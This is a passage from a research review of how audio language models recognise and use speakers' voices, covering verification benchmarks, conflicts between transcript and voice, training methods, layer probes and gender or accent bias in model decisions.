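Results from the embedding network ECAPA-TDNN help explain the contrast. It almost always ranked the right candidate first, but with a fixed threshold it rejected nearly two-thirds of the unaltered dialogues. A system can therefore separate speakers very well and still make poor judgements because its threshold is badly placed.

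Lee and colleagues conclude that audio language models can tell voices apart but don't use this ability in their judgements. That fits the results for the two larger Gemini models and Qwen3-Omni. The other nine models chose the best match less than half the time, when guessing would give 33%, so there is little sign that they can tell voices apart. Sound quality could also have helped models pick the correct candidate if it was the original recording and the other two were conversions.

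The reference recording strongly affected the answers. With it, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B accepted 32.0% of the unaltered dialogues and flagged 72.3% of the gender switches. Without it, the model accepted 98.5% and flagged 2.8%. Its default answer changed between the two conditions, and in both it hardly distinguished unaltered dialogues from those with a gender switch.

### When the words suggest another speaker

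When Lee and colleagues added the other speakers' lines in a dialogue as text, most models accepted the target speaker's voice as unchanged in nearly every case, although those lines give no evidence about whether it had changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's detection of gender switches fell from 70.3% to 3.3%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models give more weight to coherent text than to sound.

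For that model, a change in its default answer explains most of the result. Without the text, it already flagged 59.2% of the unaltered dialogues, so it had little sensitivity to the voice for the text to override. The text more clearly harmed Gemini 2.5 Pro, which detected fewer gender switches (46.8% instead of 71.6%) and wrongly flagged more unaltered dialogues (65.5% instead of 26.1%).

*Just ASR + LLM?* (2024) raised the same concern earlier. It separated questions that require recognising a voice from those that can be answered from the conversation's content. In one of its tests, What Do You Like?, two people state their preferences and the model must answer questions about one of them. WavLLM, an audio language model, did no better than its text-only equivalent.

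*HEAR Who Said What* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter test built from recordings of meetings, conversations and broadcasts, with about four speakers per clip. A typical question asks which of five sentences came from the person who said a given sentence. Each clip also has a second version in which one relevant sentence is in another speaker's voice. The words are the same but the correct answer is different, so a model that gives the same answer to both versions must get one wrong.

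The table includes A2R, a version of Qwen3-Omni that the researchers trained on speaker questions.

| Model | Matches a sentence to a voice | Same-speaker question, original clip | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 96.2% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4o audio | 60.3% | 80.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni (Instruct) | 26.1% | 59.5% | 8.6% |
| A2R | 80.1% | 91.6% | 70.8% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% | 4% |

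Qwen3-Omni answered correctly for most of the original clips, although it could hardly match a sentence to a voice. The content of a conversation often suggests who said what, and the second version removes that clue. Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly uses the voice, since it got nearly half of the pairs right, but a single swap often led it to answer incorrectly.

A model can answer wrongly on the altered clip even if it uses the voice, because the words still point to the original speaker. The test therefore measures whether the voice or the words have more influence on the answer when they conflict. The altered sentence is also synthetic, so its voice may be harder for a model to match than a real one, although human checkers confirmed every swap.

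The newest closed model in any of these tests is Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the tests don't show how well models released in the second half of 2026 use voices.

VoxPrivacy comes closest to testing a household assistant, because the model has to act on the speaker's identity without being asked about it. Wang and colleagues tested whether nine models disclosed a secret only to its owner. Most open models made the right decision about half the time, which a model could achieve by refusing everyone. The failures persisted in dialogues recorded by 18 volunteers. The models may have failed to recognise the voice, keep track of who had told the secret, or treat it as private. The researchers also ran Gemini 2.0 Flash on written versions of the dialogues with speaker tags to estimate the best achievable result.

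### What training changes

Training on pairs of recordings helps a great deal. Ren and colleagues trained Kimi-Audio on nine million pairs and compared it with ECAPA-TDNN on Chinese recordings:

| Recordings | Kimi-Audio before | After | ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter than 2 seconds | 53.7% | 80.9% | 78.8% |
| Longer than 6 seconds | 73.6% | 89.5% | 95.6% |
| Different scenes | 51.3% | 77.7% | 80.1% |

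Li and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which started with an equal error rate of 32.0% on VoxCeleb1's original list. Training the audio encoder and the language model together on 200,000 pairs lowered the rate to 7.0%. Training the encoder to classify 5,994 speakers, then freezing it and training the language model on the pairs, lowered the rate to 4.4%. On the hard list, the rate was 19.3% with joint training and 9.4% with two-stage training. The two-stage version also had over 100,000 additional training steps, so some of its advantage may come from training for longer.

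The model's ranking of pairs was stable across six versions of the question, with equal error rates between 4.3% and 4.8%. Its answers were less stable, and it rejected 93.8% of different-speaker pairs when asked in English but 79.9% when asked in Chinese.

The benefit also shrank on CN-Celeb, a collection of Chinese celebrity recordings. The equal error rate was 16.7%, no better than with the simpler training. In its actual answers, the model accepted about 65% of different-speaker pairs as the same person, so an assistant using it could reveal the mother's medical test to about two out of three strangers.

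An assistant that recognises the right voice can still respond to an impostor if the voice is cloned. In *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*, Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026) trained models to both compare speakers and detect fake speech, and found several ways to reach competitive results.

A model can improve after training because it gained information about speakers or because it learned to use information it already had. Li and colleagues changed the encoder, so their result could reflect either. For A2R, Lee and colleagues froze Qwen3-Omni's audio encoder and adapter and trained only additions to the language model. The language model therefore received the same audio vectors as before, yet accuracy at matching a sentence to a voice rose from 26.1% to 80.1%. The information must already have been in those vectors, which supports the part of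 the mismatched-decoder account that attributes such failures to what the language model has learned.

A2R was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for writing a transcript with correct speaker labels and for then answering correctly. Its training data included clips in which voice cloning had put a sentence in another speaker's voice. In one comparison, leaving out those clips lowered the share of HEAR pairs it got entirely right from 60.0% to 43.0%. Telling models without this training to label the speakers didn't help, so the answer format alone can't explain the gain.

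The gain also held for real voices. Five people recorded 50 conversations from What Do You Like?, and A2R answered 98% of the questions correctly, while the original model scored 50%, the chance rate. If many of the conversations paired a man with a woman, gender alone could have been enough to answer correctly in those cases.

### Do wrong answers mean that the voices look the same inside?

Comparing answers with internal vectors requires tests of both in the same model. Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, made such comparisons in Gemma-4-12B and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. They first measured how much a recording adds to its words, using accuracy with four kinds of input: the original recording ($O$), a synthetic reading of its transcript ($T$), the transcript alone ($A$), and the transcript with the recording ($AO$). The two measures are

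$$S = O - T, \qquad H = AO - A$$

If a model is right 60% of the time with the recording and 55% with the synthetic reading, $S$ is 5 points, and most of the model's success does not depend on hearing the original voice. On questions about general properties of a recording, such as the speaker or the emotion, $S$ averaged 9.8 points and $H$ averaged 8.0 points across 19 open models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, $S$ was 27.7 points and $H$ was 23.8 points.

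The researchers then trained linear probes on every layer of the two open models. On every task they probed, the probe on the best layer was more accurate than the model's answers. For example, when the task was to decide which of two utterances by one speaker had the higher pitch, a probe on layer 4 of Gemma-4-12B was right 97.9% of the time, while the model's answers were right 49.4% of the time, about chance.

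Unlike a prompted model, a probe learns from labelled examples of the task, and for pitch it also receives the boundaries between the two utterances. A gap between the probe's performance and the model's answers therefore doesn't by itself show that the model leaves information unused, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge.

Their training experiment strengthens the case. After they added adapters to layers where probe accuracy had been falling, the models' accuracy at counting speakers rose by more than 30 points, while the probe's accuracy changed by less than 5. The models must have become better at using information that was already largely present. Most of the improvement on general properties came from the adapters' effect on the audio vectors rather than on the question's vectors. With the adapters active only at the audio positions, Gemma-4-12B kept 76% of its gain and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B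 kept 68%.

Another possibility is that information about the speaker stays in the audio positions and so can't reach the answer. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) reports that, in four models, probes could identify spoken commands, musical genres and types of sound from the vectors of the written prompt, even when the models answered incorrectly. It didn't test speaker identity.

For individual speakers, the evidence comes from separate studies. Rahul and colleagues identified known speakers almost perfectly from an early layer of Gemma-4-12B. Billa's probe could often identify which of 40 readers was speaking from the last layer of Qwen2-Audio, the model that answered Yes to every VoxCeleb pair. But both probes were trained on recordings of the people they identified, whereas VoxCeleb verification involves new speakers. A direct comparison would compute an equal error rate from each model's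 vectors for the VoxCeleb pairs, using a scoring method trained on other speakers, and compare it with the rate from the model's answers.

Safety training can also make a model appear less able than it is. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify a speaker, so a cautious or evasive answer may reflect that training. For all these reasons, failure on a prompt is good evidence of how the model behaves with that prompt but weak evidence that it can't tell voices apart internally.

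### When nobody asks about the speaker

A voice can also change a model's output when the task has nothing to do with who is speaking. In *The Model Hears You*, He, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave three models a recording of an employee and asked whether to promote them. The recordings used 43 synthetic voices, 20 male and 23 female, all saying the same sentence about being a great construction worker or a great makeup salesperson.

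| Job | Model | Male voices promoted | Female voices promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | GPT-4o | 65.0% | 34.8% |
| Construction worker | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.0% | 47.8% |
| Construction worker | Qwen2-Audio | 45.0% | 65.2% |
| Makeup salesperson | GPT-4o | 45.0% | 26.0% |
| Makeup salesperson | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.0% | 82.6% |
| Makeup salesperson | Qwen2-Audio | 95.0% | 100.0% |

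The words were identical and the researchers always took the model's most likely output, so differences in its decisions must come almost entirely from the sound of the recordings. Whether gender caused those differences is less certain. GPT-4o promoted 13 of the 20 male construction workers and 8 of the 23 female ones. If gender made no difference, a gap at least this unlikely would arise about 7% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The researchers also found little or no bias in some other versions of the scenario.

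In *Speak Your Mind*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2025) tested speech continuation by giving four speech generators a few seconds of a synthetic voice and having them continue speaking. A separate language model, which was not given the speaker's gender, then rated transcripts of the continuations on qualities including how coherent they were, whether they kept the mood of the opening, and how capable and assertive the speaker appeared.

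Gender systematically affected these three scores in only one generator, VAE-GSLM. VAE-GSLM was also the only one that reproduced distinct voices, with an average ECAPA-TDNN similarity to the original of 0.50 for male voices and 0.57 for female voices. Two of the others each used the same voice for every input. The result fits the idea that a generator has to preserve a voice before the voice can influence its words, but one generator isn't enough to establish that. Making the voices breathy or creaky had no detectable effect on the text.

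The gender effect may not come entirely from the voices. The study used 299 openings, each in four voice qualities, or 1,196 prompts in total. The researchers analysed the 635 prompts on which every generator succeeded. That is 53% of 1,196, which matches VAE-GSLM's success rate, so each opening seems to have had only one speaker. If so, the male and female prompts contained different words, unless the openings came in matched pairs. Repeating each opening in both a male and a female voice would remove this problem.

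Klejch (2026), in *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, compared six accents and two genders and found that accent and gender together affected how long models' replies were and how closely they matched the prompts. Accent may affect replies because the model misunderstands some of the words. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested for this and found that Qwen3-Omni and OmniVinci transcribed all the accents about equally well, with word error rates between 5.8% and 9.1%, so transcription errors would be unlikely to explain differences in their replies.

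In the same study, Qwen3-Omni named the speaker's gender correctly 98.3% of the time but the accent only 25.0% of the time, where chance is 16.7%. A model could still respond differently to an accent it can't name, so asking it to name an attribute doesn't test whether the attribute affects its replies.

### Reactions to a group and to an individual

Most of these experiments compare groups of voices, so they can't show that a model responds to one person. In the promotion test, GPT-4o may have responded to differences finer than gender, because it promoted only 13 of the 20 male voices although all 20 said the same words. Pitch, speaking rate or some detail of the synthetic audio could explain this. The test used only one recording of each sentence per voice, so a second recording of the same voice might also have reversed the decision.

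Repeated recordings can separate these cases. Suppose two women with the same accent and similar pitch each record the sentence ten times on the same microphone, and a model promotes one nine times and the other twice. The difference depends on who is speaking and can't come from gender or accent. If each woman gets about five promotions, the model is reacting to something that changes from one recording to the next.

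He and colleagues also asked models to name 12 public figures from clips published after GPT-4o's training data ended. They first removed every clip whose speaker the model could identify from the transcript. When it didn't refuse to answer, GPT-4o correctly named Donald Trump in 100% of clips, Kamala Harris in 72.1% and the poet Ocean Vuong in 11.5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less accurate, and Qwen2-Audio scored 0% for most of the 12 people.

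GPT-4o's results are hard to explain by gender or accent alone, since many people share both. But it could have combined those cues with what the speakers said. For example, a transcript about farming may not be enough to identify the activist Vandana Shiva, but it might be if GPT-4o also hears that the speaker is a woman with an Indian accent. Having another woman with a similar accent read the transcript would show whether GPT-4o recognises Shiva's own voice.
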